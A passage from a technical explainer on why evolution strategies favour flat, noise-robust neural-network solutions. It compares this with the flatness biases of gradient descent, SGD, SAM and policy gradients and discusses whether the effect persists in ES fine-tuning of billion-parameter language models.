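The test used the same noise that ES had trained on. Lehman and colleagues took this noise from the settings that Salimans and colleagues had chosen for performance, so nobody had tuned it for this result. Still, the test mainly confirms that ES achieves what it optimizes. It does not show whether the networks withstand other disturbances. Lehman and colleagues speculated that they might tolerate noise in the environment, but *Back to Basics* (2018) found that even some of the best Atari policies from its own ES runs did not.

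The amount of training also differed:

| Method | Updates or generations | Simulation used |
|---|---|---|
| ES | 100 | 1,000,000 episodes |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,000 | 62,505,000 episodes |
| TRPO | 350 | 21,504,000 steps |

An episode contains many steps, so TRPO used the least simulation. More simulation doesn't explain the robustness ranking, because the genetic algorithm used by far the most and came last. However, the methods with fewer updates produced more robust networks. This may be a coincidence, since an update means something different in each method, but the experiment cannot rule out the number of updates as an explanation.

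Weight size is another possible cause, because every network received the same absolute noise. *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (2019), whose tasks included the humanoid with a network of the same size, found that weights stayed much smaller under OpenAI's version of ES than under three other evolution strategies. Noise of 0.02 changes a small weight proportionally more, but small weights in later layers also amplify the disturbance less, so it is hard to say which method this favours.

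A more direct test would be to train networks with ES on the walking task using several values of σ. If the smoothed objective causes the robustness, networks trained with less noise should be more fragile. Lehman and colleagues varied σ only in the toy landscapes. The robustness score is also a median, so almost half of a network's copies could fall over immediately without lowering it.

### The same test on other tasks

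Nisioti and colleagues compared ES with a genetic algorithm and with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used relative of TRPO), giving every method the same amount of simulation. They changed the task repeatedly during training and tested each network on the task it had just learned. For the smaller networks, they scaled the noise to the size of the weights in each layer. They then measured how much noise made half of 64 perturbed copies fail the task.

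| Task | Parameters | Noise tolerated by ES, relative to PPO | Noise tolerated by the genetic algorithm, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 386 | 34 | 15 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | 435 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| MountainCar (driving a weak car uphill) | 371 | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| MiniGrid (finding a goal in a room) | 7,758 | 5.6 | 2.3 |

ES tolerated significantly more noise than PPO on all four tasks. On measures based on Lehman and colleagues' robustness score, it typically led by a factor of 3.4 to 5.7. Networks trained by every method became more fragile as training went on, which makes the unequal training of the walkers a more serious concern. But the methods had equal budgets in these experiments, and ES was still more robust.

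The genetic algorithm did better here than in the walking test, beating the policy gradient method on three tasks out of four. This may be partly because Nisioti and colleagues tested the average of its population, whereas Lehman and colleagues tested a single member. The exception was MountainCar, where the algorithm could reduce the size of its own mutations, which had fallen to 0.00001 in the second half of training. The networks in the population had become nearly identical, so selection no longer tested whether they could withstand larger changes. This fits the idea that noise during training produces robustness, although the experiment was not designed to test it.

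Nisioti and colleagues also tested whether using random noise unfairly favours ES. PPO follows gradients, so its networks might better tolerate changes in the directions it actually takes. They moved each PPO network along the path it later took to learn the next task, and compared this with random moves of the same size. Typically, PPO's networks lost the ability to do the old task just as soon either way.

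ES's lead was much smaller on larger networks. The network for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had 19,590 parameters, and the one for Kinetix, a set of physics puzzles presented as images, had 1,128,256. Both used tanh units, like the humanoid's network, so Nisioti and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to all weights, as Lehman and colleagues had done. ES was between 1.05 and 1.78 times as robust as PPO, measured by how much the noise changed the networks' actions.

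ES no longer had a lead over PPO on Kinetix when robustness was measured by reward. With noise of 0.02, the size used in ES training, 6% of the perturbations made an ES network lose a level it had solved, compared with 7% for PPO and 28% for the genetic algorithm. With twice as much noise, the figures were 23% for ES and 20% for PPO. The ES networks' weights were about 26 times as large as PPO's, so PPO withstood far more noise relative to the size of its weights.

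This is a real failure to reproduce the walking test result, since ES solutions were no more robust even to the noise ES used in training. The number of parameters can't be singled out as the cause, because the task, the type of network and some details of the ES update also changed. ES learned the Kinetix levels better than the policy gradient methods with the same budget, so it can do well without being unusually robust.

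HalfCheetah looks more like the Narrowing Path. The runner's reward peaks at one target speed. PPO and its variants reached higher rewards than ES, even when the task never changed. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that good solutions on this task are finely tuned, and that gradient steps can climb narrow peaks that ES smooths over.

### Survival of the flattest

Biologists had already seen slower but sturdier competitors win in populations of evolving computer programs. These "digital organisms" copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processor time. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) started with 40 of them and evolved two populations from each for 1,000 generations, one at 0.5 mutations per genome in each round of copying and the other at 2.

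In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. Wilke and colleagues made the organisms in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the faster organism won when mutations were rare and the slower one won when they were common. Wilke and Adami (2003) report in *Evolution of mutational robustness* that in two pairs the faster organism copied itself more than ten times as fast as the slower one.

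A population grows at its copying speed multiplied by the share of its offspring that survive their mutations. Wilke and Adami give an example in which strain A copies itself 1.1 times as fast as strain B, but mutations are twice as likely to ruin it. At a mutation rate of μ, the surviving shares are e^(−0.4μ) for A and e^(−0.2μ) for B. A therefore grows faster when μ = 0.1 (1.06 against 0.98), but B grows faster when μ = 1 (0.82 against 0.74). Their growth rates are equal at μ = 0.48.

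Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, reran the competitions with the same 12 pairs. The slow organisms could still win, but the switch was sensitive to the random priorities that determine which organisms get processor time at the start. When each run had new priorities, the average switching point rose from about 1.4 mutations per genome to 2.0, and one pair showed no clear pattern. Comas and colleagues doubted that the effect extends to real viruses, which usually have about one mutation per genome or fewer.

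Like evolution in the digital organisms, ES favours the cloud with the best average, and more noise shifts the advantage from high, narrow peaks to lower, broader ones. The noise is also imposed from outside in both cases, since the organisms couldn't lower their mutation rate and ES with fixed σ can't shrink its cloud.

ES searches differently from evolving digital organisms, however. The organisms inherit mutations, so a single mutant that lands on a distant flat peak can found a new strain that eventually replaces the old one. ES discards all its copies after each update and draws new ones around the centre, so a copy that lands on a distant peak only pulls the centre slightly towards it. In the digital experiment, the researchers also made both types of organism compete directly, whereas ES can compare two peaks only if its cloud of copies reaches both.

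The genetic algorithm in the walking test resembles the digital organisms more than ES does, since its networks inherit mutations and compete to survive, but it produced the most fragile walkers. Survival of the flattest requires a high mutation rate, and the algorithm's mutations were only a ninth the size of the ES noise. It also kept the top 5% of each generation, so a network could remain a successful parent even if most of its offspring failed.

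## How this differs from the flatness that gradient descent prefers

Gradient descent trains a single network rather than a cloud of them. It also avoids the sharpest parts of the landscape, because its steps can overshoot and the data make them noisy. Some of these effects penalise almost the same curvature as ES does, but others can reverse the order in which ES ranks two solutions.

### Steps that overshoot

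In a valley with curvature S and loss ½Sx², the slope at x is Sx, so a gradient descent step with learning rate α moves the network from x to (1 − αS)x. Along a in the toy network, the curvature is 4, so each step with a learning rate of 0.05 leaves 80% of the distance to the valley floor. At a learning rate of 0.5, the factor 1 − αS is −1, and the network jumps from one wall to the other forever. At any higher learning rate, every jump lands further from the floor. Gradient descent is therefore unstable wherever the largest curvature exceeds 2/α.

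In the experiments of *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), which used the full dataset at every step, the largest eigenvalue rose to the limit of 2/α and hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. Nobody has yet explained why the curvature rises.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why training doesn't diverge at this point. When the network swings a distance x to either side of the valley floor, the average slope it meets includes an extra term, ½x² times the gradient of the largest eigenvalue. That term pushes the network towards wider parts of the valley. The swings grow until they have pushed it onto flatter ground, and then they shrink. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the largest eigenvalue of an image classifier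 reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps and stayed close to it. A second eigenvalue did the same about 700 steps later.

Averaged over the swings, the network moves as if it were descending

L(θ) + ½⟨H(θ), Σ⟩

Σ is the covariance of the swings, which training treats as fixed when it computes each gradient. The angle brackets mean that we multiply the two matrices entry by entry and sum the products. The copies in ES have a covariance matrix with σ² in every diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this matrix for Σ turns the second term into (σ²/2) · Tr(H), the trace term of the smoothed objective. ES and large-step gradient descent thus penalise curvature by the same rule, but with different covariances.

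The cloud in gradient descent covers only the directions that have reached the threshold, and its size adjusts itself. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) describes the result as ordinary descent within the region where the largest eigenvalue is at most 2/α. At the boundary of this region, Σ takes whatever value keeps the network inside, and elsewhere in the region it is zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200, so this effect does not favour a largest curvature of 10 over one of 190, whereas ES penalises every unit of curvature. The limit can be exceeded slightly. In *Edge Flow* (2026), the largest eigenvalue settled somewhat above 2/α once several eigenvalues had reached the threshold.

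### A penalty on steep paths

Stable steps have a subtler effect. If the toy network slid downhill continuously for as long as one step of 0.05 lasts, a would go from 1 to 0.819. A single step takes it to 0.8, because the step uses the starting slope all the way. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked out which loss would make a continuous slide end almost where the step ends:

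L(θ) + (α/4) · |∇L(θ)|²

On this modified loss, the toy network slides to 0.803. The formula comes from comparing a slide with a step on the original loss. A slide of duration α moves the network by −α∇L + ½α²H∇L, plus smaller terms, while a step moves it by only −α∇L. Adding −½αH∇L to the slide's velocity cancels the ½α²H∇L term. Since H∇L is half the gradient of |∇L|², the added velocity is the negative gradient of the penalty.

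The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't make one minimum better than another. It favours a less steep route, which can lead to a different solution when there are many. In the earlier example of two lists, y and z, that have to multiply to 1, the penalty is (α/2) · L · (|y|² + |z|²), the loss times the same sum of squares that gives the trace at a solution. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance |y|² − |z|² by 1 − α²r², where r = y·z − 1 is the remaining error. Gradient descent therefore balances the lists less and less as the error disappears, while ES goes on balancing them after the error has gone.

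Barrett and Dherin tested a version with one number in each list and found that larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller parameters. In image classifiers, larger learning rates went with flatter solutions. To check whether the penalty could cause the benefits, they also added it to the loss explicitly, and test accuracy improved. But Cohen and colleagues found that the modified loss predicted the path of gradient descent only slightly better than the plain loss while training was stable, and failed to predict it at the edge of stability. Most of the difference between gradient descent and a continuous slide arises at the edge, so overshooting is probably the stronger of the two effects.

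### Noise from the data

SGD follows slopes that differ from batch to batch. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) applies the same penalty to each batch, using that batch's loss and gradient instead of the full ones. Suppose half the batches have a slope of 3 at some point and the other half have a slope of −3. The full gradient is zero, but the average squared slope is 9, so the batch version of the penalty can still favour solutions where the examples have similar slopes.

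The data also determine which directions have the most batch noise. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) compared the covariance of the gradient noise with the Fisher matrix, which records how strongly each change to the parameters affects the network's predictions. The two were close to proportional in every configuration they tested, although the size of the noise didn't follow the ratio of learning rate to batch size that their theory assumed. In ES, the noise added to the copies doesn't depend on the data. Batch noise also fades if the network fits every example perfectly, because every batch then has a slope of zero.

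Batch noise lowers the curvature at which training settles. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, estimate that the largest eigenvalue ends up below 2/α by

α · b · v / (4p)

Here p is the rate at which training would otherwise sharpen the network, b is the strength with which swings flatten it, and v is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. Noise in other directions doesn't enter the formula. Noise keeps the network swinging even below the threshold, and the swings push it towards flatter regions. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, so they give flatter solutions. If halving the batch doubles v and changes nothing else, the gap doubles too. According to *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), it is the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient that reaches 2/α under SGD.

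Noise in the labels brings SGD much closer to ES. Zhang and colleagues cite proofs that SGD reduces the Hessian trace of overparameterised networks when the training labels contain random errors. To see why, suppose a network already fits every example and its loss is half the squared error. Each training step uses one example, with a random error of standard deviation s added to its label. In a direction with curvature h, the variance of the gradient noise is s²h, so sharper directions receive more noise. The slope that pulls the parameters back is also proportional to h, so the two effects cancel and the parameters jitter with a variance of about αs²/2 in every curved direction.

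That distribution is nearly the same as the one ES samples with σ = s√(α/2), and it gives the same trace penalty. With a learning rate of 0.01 and label errors of 0.1, the equivalent σ is about 0.007. ES also perturbs the directions with no curvature, but to this order of approximation that doesn't change the loss.

### Looking for flat regions on purpose

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a gradient method designed to find flat solutions. It minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters:

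max L(θ + δ), over all δ no longer than ρ

SAM penalises the worst perturbation, while ES penalises the average one. At the bottom of a smooth valley, the worst perturbation of length ρ is in the direction with the largest curvature λ, and it raises the loss by ½ρ²λ. Finding the exact worst point would take a lot of computation, so SAM uses one gradient to find an uphill direction and a second to measure the slope after moving that way. As *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* points out, this takes two gradient computations per step instead of one.

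The batch size changes what SAM penalises. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that with one example per batch, SAM minimises the trace of the Hessian rather than its largest eigenvalue. When a network with a single output fits an example exactly, that example's loss curves in only one direction, so its Hessian's largest eigenvalue equals the trace. Averaging these traces over all examples gives the trace of the full loss's Hessian.

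### ES has an edge of stability too

So far the trace penalty in ES has come from its objective. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability*, found a second source in its dynamics. They studied ES with one pair of copies per step. Such a step always goes along a random direction, so an error in one parameter spills over into all the others. On a quadratic valley with curvatures λᵢ, they proved that the largest stable learning rate is the one at which

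Σ αλᵢ / (2(1 − αλᵢ)) = 1, with αλᵢ below 1 in every direction

If no single curvature dominates, the limit is close to 2/Tr(H). This form of ES becomes unstable when the sum of the curvatures is too large, whereas gradient descent becomes unstable when any one curvature is too large.

Song and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a subset of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Under ES, the trace rose and then settled slightly below 2/α. They saw similar behaviour in other kinds of network. When they raised the learning rate midway through training, the loss spiked and the trace fell sharply, then climbed to the new, lower threshold.

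Song and colleagues also varied σ with the learning rate fixed. When σ was 0.001 or less, the trace rose to the edge, where the learning rate limits it. When σ was 0.003 or more, the trace levelled off far below the edge. The edge can't explain this difference, because 2/α was the same in every run. They attribute it to the trace term in the smoothed objective, which keeps the trace lower when the noise is larger.

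Averaging over more copies weakens the first effect. With K pairs per step, the variance of the update's random error falls by a factor of K, and the stability limit rises by a factor of up to K, until it approaches that of gradient descent. The second effect remains because averaging doesn't change the smoothed objective. Momentum lets gradient descent stay stable in sharper valleys, but it makes ES less stable because it accumulates the random errors.

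| Method | What it penalises | Directions of the disturbance | Reach | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | Trace | All equally | Finite, set by σ | Objective, plus dynamics at large steps |
| Large-step gradient descent | Largest eigenvalue above 2/α | Only the sharpest | Local | Dynamics |
| Finite-step penalty | Steepness of the path | Along the gradient | Local | Dynamics |
| Minibatch SGD | Largest eigenvalue, with a limit below 2/α | Shaped by the data | Local | Dynamics |
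| SGD with label noise | Trace | All curved directions equally | Local | Dynamics |
| SAM | Largest eigenvalue, or trace at batch size one | Uphill | Finite, set by ρ | Objective |

"Local" means the effect depends on derivatives near the current parameters. The swings and jitter of gradient descent cover some distance, but nobody sets that distance in advance.

### Two minima ranked in opposite orders

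Two hypothetical minima, A and B, lie in a space of 60 parameters, and both have a loss of zero. A has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and is flat in the other 58. B has a curvature of 2 in all 60 directions. The trace of the Hessian is 101 at A and 120 at B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of ES copies, σ = 0.01 | 0.00505 | 0.00600 |
| Factor per step in the sharpest direction, gradient descent with α = 0.03 | −2 | 0.94 |
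| Worst loss within a distance of 0.1, as in SAM | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The smoothed objective is better at A than at B, but gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.03 can't stay at A, because the curvature there exceeds the stability threshold of 2/0.03, or about 67. If it starts 0.001 away from the minimum in the sharpest direction, it is more than 1 away after ten steps. It does settle at B. SAM also favours B, by a factor of fifty.

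A does well on average because random noise rarely points along its one sharp direction. If we draw a random perturbation at each minimum, the one at A does less damage about 72% of the time. But the worst perturbations at A are far worse than any of the same length at B, so A is more vulnerable to deliberate changes.

The reversal is between the objective of ES and the dynamics of gradient descent. ES could not settle at A with the same learning rate of 0.03, because it becomes unstable there above 0.02 even with an unlimited population. With a single pair of copies, the limits are about 0.0067 at A and 0.016 at B, so at a learning rate of 0.01 this form of ES can settle only at B. Below 0.0067 it is stable at both minima, and the smoothed objective favours A. Gradient descent is also stable at both minima at these learning rates, so its stability limit no longer distinguishes them.

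### Noise in the actions instead of the parameters

Policy gradient methods also maximise an average, but over random actions. A robot that sometimes slips during training will get a better average reward if it keeps away from the edge of a cliff. This resembles how ES favours broad peaks, except that the peak has to be broad in the space of actions.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, y and z, its action is the number y·z, and its reward is −(action − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both produce the best action. Adding random noise with standard deviation s to the action lowers the average reward by s² for both settings. Adding noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each parameter lowers it by about 0.02 at (1, 1) and by about 1.00 at (10, 0.1). The policy gradient objective depends only on what the policy does, so it is the same for both settings. The ES objective also depends on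 how the parameters produce that behaviour, so it is higher at (1, 1).

Action noise is usually resampled at every step, so its effects may partly cancel, while a change to the parameters lasts for the whole episode and can push every action the same way. In most policy gradient methods, the policy can also learn to act less randomly, which weakens the smoothing just as shrinking σ does in ES.

Random actions may still make parameters flatter indirectly. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained 50 policies with PPO to control two simulated chaotic systems. They used five levels of entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting randomly, including no bonus. The bonus fell to zero a quarter of the way through, so all the policies finished training on the same objective. They then added noise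 to the policies' observations. In one system, policies that had started with a larger bonus coped better. In the other, a moderate bonus helped but the largest made things worse.

The more robust policies also tended to have a smaller Fisher trace, meaning that small parameter changes affected their action probabilities less. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues take this as support for a link between robustness and flatness. But the Fisher trace of a Gaussian policy also falls when the policy acts more randomly, so it doesn't measure flatness alone. An indirect effect of this kind might explain some of TRPO's robustness in the walking test, though the experiment measured tolerance to noisy observations rather than noisy parameters.

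### When ES was almost indistinguishable from noisy SGD

With small enough noise, ES should behave like gradient descent with a poor estimate of the slope. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) tested this on MNIST, where backpropagation could supply the true gradient for comparison. The network had 3,274,634 parameters, and each update used 10,000 copies with σ = 0.002.

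The correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient of the same batch averaged only 3.9%, compared with 39% between the gradients of two random batches. ES still reached 96.99% accuracy after 2,000 updates, while SGD reached 98.69%. Small steps in mostly random directions still make progress if their useful parts add up while their random parts largely cancel.

Zhang, Clune and Stanley then built a cheap stand-in for ES by adding random noise to the true gradient until the correlation matched. Its learning curve was almost identical to that of ES, down to the small fluctuations, which must therefore have come from the batches rather than the noise. They used the stand-in to predict longer runs of 40,000 updates:

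| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 99.11% |
| Stand-in with 20% correlation | 98.99% |
| Stand-in with 4% correlation | 98.39% |

They needed about 274,000 copies to reach a correlation of 20%, which they regarded as the point where ES would match SGD.

We would expect these correlations if the loss were linear. With k random directions and d parameters, the expected correlation is about √(k/(k + d)). If the copies came in mirrored pairs, as in Salimans and colleagues' method, 10,000 copies give 5,000 directions and a correlation of 3.9%, and 274,000 copies give 20%. Curvature apparently had almost no effect on the estimates. That fits the small σ, at which the trace would have to be 5,000 for the trace term to add 0.01 to the loss.

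The experiment shows that ES can follow the ordinary gradient closely, but it gives little evidence about ES with larger noise. Zhang, Clune and Stanley expected ES and gradient descent to diverge as σ grows, and referred readers to the walking-robot study, which Clune and Stanley also worked on. Their own experiment compared accuracy, not flatness, so even there the two methods might have produced networks with different tolerance to noise.

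### A difference of kind or of degree

On a smooth loss with small noise, ES, large-step gradient descent and SGD with label noise all penalise curvature through the same expression, ½⟨H, Σ⟩, and differ only in the value of Σ. That difference is enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. But a developer who switched from SGD to ES with σ as small as the value used on MNIST would have little reason to expect a new kind of solution.

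With larger noise or a jagged reward, the two preferences differ in kind, because ES can detect a cliff that is too far away to affect the slope and curvature at the current point. Some of the perturbed copies land beyond it and lower the average reward. The pressure towards flatness in gradient descent also depends on the learning rate. As the rate approaches zero, the overshooting and the finite-step penalty disappear, and the jitter from noisy batches shrinks. The smoothed objective of ES is the same at any learning rate, as long as σ stays fixed.

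Backpropagation can optimise the same smoothed objective as ES if the loss is differentiable. A developer can add Gaussian noise to the parameters, compute the gradient there and apply it to the undisturbed network. Averaged over the noise, these updates follow the gradient of that objective exactly. The fundamental difference is therefore whether training optimises a neighbourhood of parameters or a single point. ES clearly optimises a neighbourhood only when σ is large enough that the loss within it differs from what the slope at its centre would predict.

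## Whether the preference survives in models with billions of parameters

The copies of the walking robot's network had noise of 0.02 in each parameter. Language-model runs use noise of about 0.001, and smaller noise brings the smoothed objective closer to the plain reward. But a language model has tens of thousands of times as many parameters, and ES disturbs all of them at once. It is unclear from theory whether the smaller noise or the larger number of parameters matters more. Experiments from 2026 show that noise of the usual size does hurt fine-tuned language models, so flatter solutions have at least some advantage under ES.

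### How fast the noise has to shrink

Sarkar and colleagues worked out what the average ES update approaches as the number of parameters, d, goes to infinity. They allowed σ to change with d.

Their clearest case is a cubic reward, the simplest kind whose curvature changes from place to place. The slope of its smoothed objective is exactly

∇J = ∇f + (σ²/2) · ∇Tr(H)

The second term is the preference for robust parameters, since it points towards places where the reward curves downwards less. Its size depends on how many curvatures change together. Suppose that moving one unit in some direction reduces the downward curvature by c in all d directions. The trace then changes by cd, and ES gets an extra slope of cσ²d/2. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the term is of order σ²d unless the changes in curvature cancel out. This gives three regimes:

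| Regime | How σ shrinks as d grows | Noise length σ√d | What happens to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised | Faster than d^(−1/2) | Goes to zero | It approaches the plain gradient |
| Critical | In proportion to d^(−1/2) | Stays constant | It can keep a trace term as large as the gradient |
| Divergent | More slowly, or not at all | Grows without limit | The trace term can grow without limit |

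The proof for the linearised regime covers more than cubics, including rewards with jumps, as long as the reward is smooth within some fixed distance of the centre and does not grow too fast further out. When σ shrinks faster than d^(−1/2), the cloud eventually fits inside the smooth region and keeps contracting until the reward across it is nearly linear. The average of a linear reward over the cloud equals the reward at its centre, so ES moves in the direction that backpropagation would give, and the preference for robust parameters fades.

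In the divergent regime, the preference for solutions that survive parameter changes can instead dominate the update. Normalising the scores keeps the step from growing too large, but the trace term can still determine most of its direction.

### One model is not a series

The noise lengths of actual networks are nowhere near zero:

| Network | Parameters | σ | Noise length σ√d |
|---|---|---|---|
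| MNIST classifier | 3.3 million | 0.002 | 3.6 |
| Walking humanoid | 167,000 | 0.02 | 8.2 |
| Language model | 4 billion | 0.0015 | 95 |

The noise in each parameter of the language model is about a thirteenth of the humanoid's, but the whole noise vector is more than ten times as long. The two vectors would be equally long if the language model's σ were about 0.00013. Based on length alone, we would expect smoothing to matter more in the language model.

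However, the regimes describe how σ changes along a series of networks, so we can't tell which regime a single model belongs to from its one σ and one d. For example, a σ of 0.0015 at four billion parameters fits both the rule σ = 6,000,000/d, which belongs to the linearised regime, and a constant σ of 0.0015, which belongs to the divergent one.

The strength of the preference also depends on the shape of the landscape. With noise of length 95, the extra slope is 4,500c if the curvature changes by c in all four billion directions, but about 0.0001c if it changes by c in only 100 of them.

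The theory also keeps the length of the parameter vector fixed as the network grows, so each parameter has to shrink. In ordinary networks, the vector gets longer. A layer with n inputs and n outputs usually starts with weights of about 1/√n, so its n² weights form a vector of length about √n. We therefore can't assume that noise of length 95 is equally disruptive in networks of different sizes.

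The plateaus and cliffs in a reward for right answers break another assumption. ES learns nothing if all the copies stay on the same plateau. To test how often this happens, Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, made 200 mirrored pairs of copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with σ = 0.001 and gave them 16 school maths problems. In 81% of the pairs, the two copies got different numbers of answers right.

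The cloud therefore reaches across the cliffs, but smoothing them out is not the same as favouring robust parameters. Averaging over many small cliffs may only reveal a gentle underlying slope. For ES to favour one solution over another because it is broad, the shape of the landscape must also change on the scale of the whole cloud.

### Building the noise from thin matrices

The theory accompanies a method called EGGROLL, which makes large populations affordable. Most of a network's parameters sit in matrices. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, standard ES draws mn random numbers per copy. EGGROLL draws two thin matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with only r columns, and uses their product as the noise:

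E = ABᵀ/√r

With r = 1 and a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million. EGGROLL also saves computation. Every copy has to multiply its input by the original matrix plus noise, and EGGROLL can multiply by the original matrix, which takes most of the computation, for all copies together. The correction for each copy takes very little computation. With large populations, this made training of billion-parameter models about a hundred times as fast as standard ES, at up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

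Each copy's noise is restricted, but the update is not, because it sums the noise of many copies. Sarkar and colleagues used populations of up to 1,048,576 to train a small recurrent language model from scratch using only integer arithmetic. The model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of test text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) they trained by backpropagation with plain SGD. The two models also differ in architecture and number format, so the gap isn't due to the training method alone.

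The entries of E are uncorrelated and have the same variance as ordinary Gaussian noise, so the average reward over the cloud has the same trace term. But the EGGROLL update approximates the slope of the standard smoothed objective, with an error that falls in proportion to 1/r. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that noise with r = 1 is good enough in very large networks, provided that σ shrinks faster than d^(−1/2). The preference for robust parameters disappears when σ shrinks that fast, so the proof doesn't guarantee that EGGROLL with r = 1 reproduces the preference if it survives in a real model.

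### Better models from worse copies

The best evidence on real language models comes from *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), which found that ES can keep improving a model while every noisy copy it scores is worse than the model itself.

They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on four-by-four Sudoku and on Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Each run had 500 updates with 30 copies, σ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0005, and every copy attempted the same 800 problems. They also scored the centre at each update.

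At first, many of the copies beat the centre. Partway through training, almost none did, though the centre kept improving. The same happened with OLMo 2 7B, another language model, and with an image classifier of 60,000 parameters that started from random weights. The effect was stronger when the copies attempted more problems, because a bad copy was then less likely to score well by luck.

To find out why the copies did worse, Dailey and colleagues took models from different stages of training and made 300 perturbed copies of each, with noise sizes from σ = 0.0001 to 0.002. Before training, noise hardly changed the average score, though larger noise spread the scores out more. After 100 updates, larger noise consistently lowered the average score. After 500 updates the drop was larger, and on Sudoku the copies perturbed at the noise size used in training scored several standard deviations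 below the unperturbed model.

The ranking of the copies' scores still showed which way to move the parameters, because a direction that did less damage than another at large noise usually also scored better at small noise. The ranking stays useful because the copies all lie at almost the same distance from the centre. With seven billion parameters, these distances typically differ by less than a thousandth of one percent. Curvature that is equal in all directions therefore lowers every copy's score by almost the same amount, and normalising the scores removes this effect.

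Curvature lowers the centre's score much less than the copies' scores because the centre moves a much shorter distance. Each copy lies about 84 units from the centre. The update averages 30 noise vectors, which largely cancel, so it moves the centre only about 7.6 units. The damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the centre's loss is only about 1/120 of a copy's. If the copies score 0.12 below the centre on average, curvature lowers the centre's score by only 0.001, and the update is a net improvement if moving uphill raises the score by more than that.

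Averaging does more than shorten the step. When Dailey and colleagues moved the centre towards the best of the 30 copies, but only as far as a normal update would move it, the model improved clearly less than with the full update.

### The best size of noise

When Dailey and colleagues tried smaller values of σ on Sudoku (0.0001 and 0.00025), more of the copies beat the centre, but the model learned much less.

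The reason is that the reward is jagged. Along a straight line through parameter space, accuracy jumps up and down over distances much shorter than the training noise. Dailey and colleagues treat these jumps as random measurement error with standard deviation s. When the copies are close to the centre, the real differences in their reward are small and the error hides them. Farther away, curvature adds differences unrelated to the slope at the centre.

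Let g be the gradient at the centre and Q the downward curvature, which is the Hessian of the reward with its sign reversed. The correlation between a copy's score and how far its noise points uphill is then

ρ = σ|g| / √(σ²|g|² + ½σ⁴Tr(Q²) + s²)

The expected gain from one update, leaving out smaller terms, is

αρ|g| − (α²/2N) · Tr(Q)

The first part is the progress uphill, and the second is the damage from the random part of the step. Changing σ affects only ρ. To make ρ as large as possible, we divide its numerator and denominator by σ and minimise s²/σ² + ½σ²Tr(Q²), which gives

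σ* = (2s²/Tr(Q²))^(1/4)

The best noise scale therefore depends only weakly on the error. If s quadruples, σ* doubles. In the Sudoku runs, performance after 300 updates peaked at an intermediate σ.

At σ*, curvature contributes exactly as much to the variance of the scores as the measurement error does. The average copy then lies below the centre by

½ · √r · √(1 − ρ²) standard deviations

where r = Tr(Q)²/Tr(Q²) is roughly the number of directions that have substantial curvature. With 100 equally curved directions and almost no slope left to climb, that is five standard deviations, so all 30 copies would almost certainly be worse than the centre. Dailey and colleagues conclude that the paradox is a by-product of a well-chosen σ.

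### What flatness could be worth

These runs show that the smoothed objective and the plain reward differ at language-model scale. The gap between them, which is the centre's score minus the average score of the copies, limits how much ES can gain from flatness. If the copies average 0.1 below the centre, a perfectly flat solution with the same score at the centre would raise the smoothed objective by 0.1, as much as ten percentage points of accuracy would. Before training, the gap was close to zero, so flatness was worth almost nothing. By the end, the gap was large enough that a flatter solution could meaningfully raise the smoothed objective.

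ES may not act on that incentive. Dailey and colleagues' mathematical model has the same curvature everywhere, like the toy network, so it explains the paradox without any preference for robust parameters. ES can favour robust parameters only if flatter solutions that are about equally good lie nearby and it reaches them before training stops.

Reaching them could take a long time. In the earlier example of two lists of numbers that have to multiply to 1, noise of 0.1 halves the imbalance between the lists in about 35,000 steps. With the same learning rate and noise of 0.001, halving it would take 10,000 times as long. A language model's landscape may be much more sharply curved than the one in this example, which would make the process faster, but fine-tuning runs often have only a few hundred updates.

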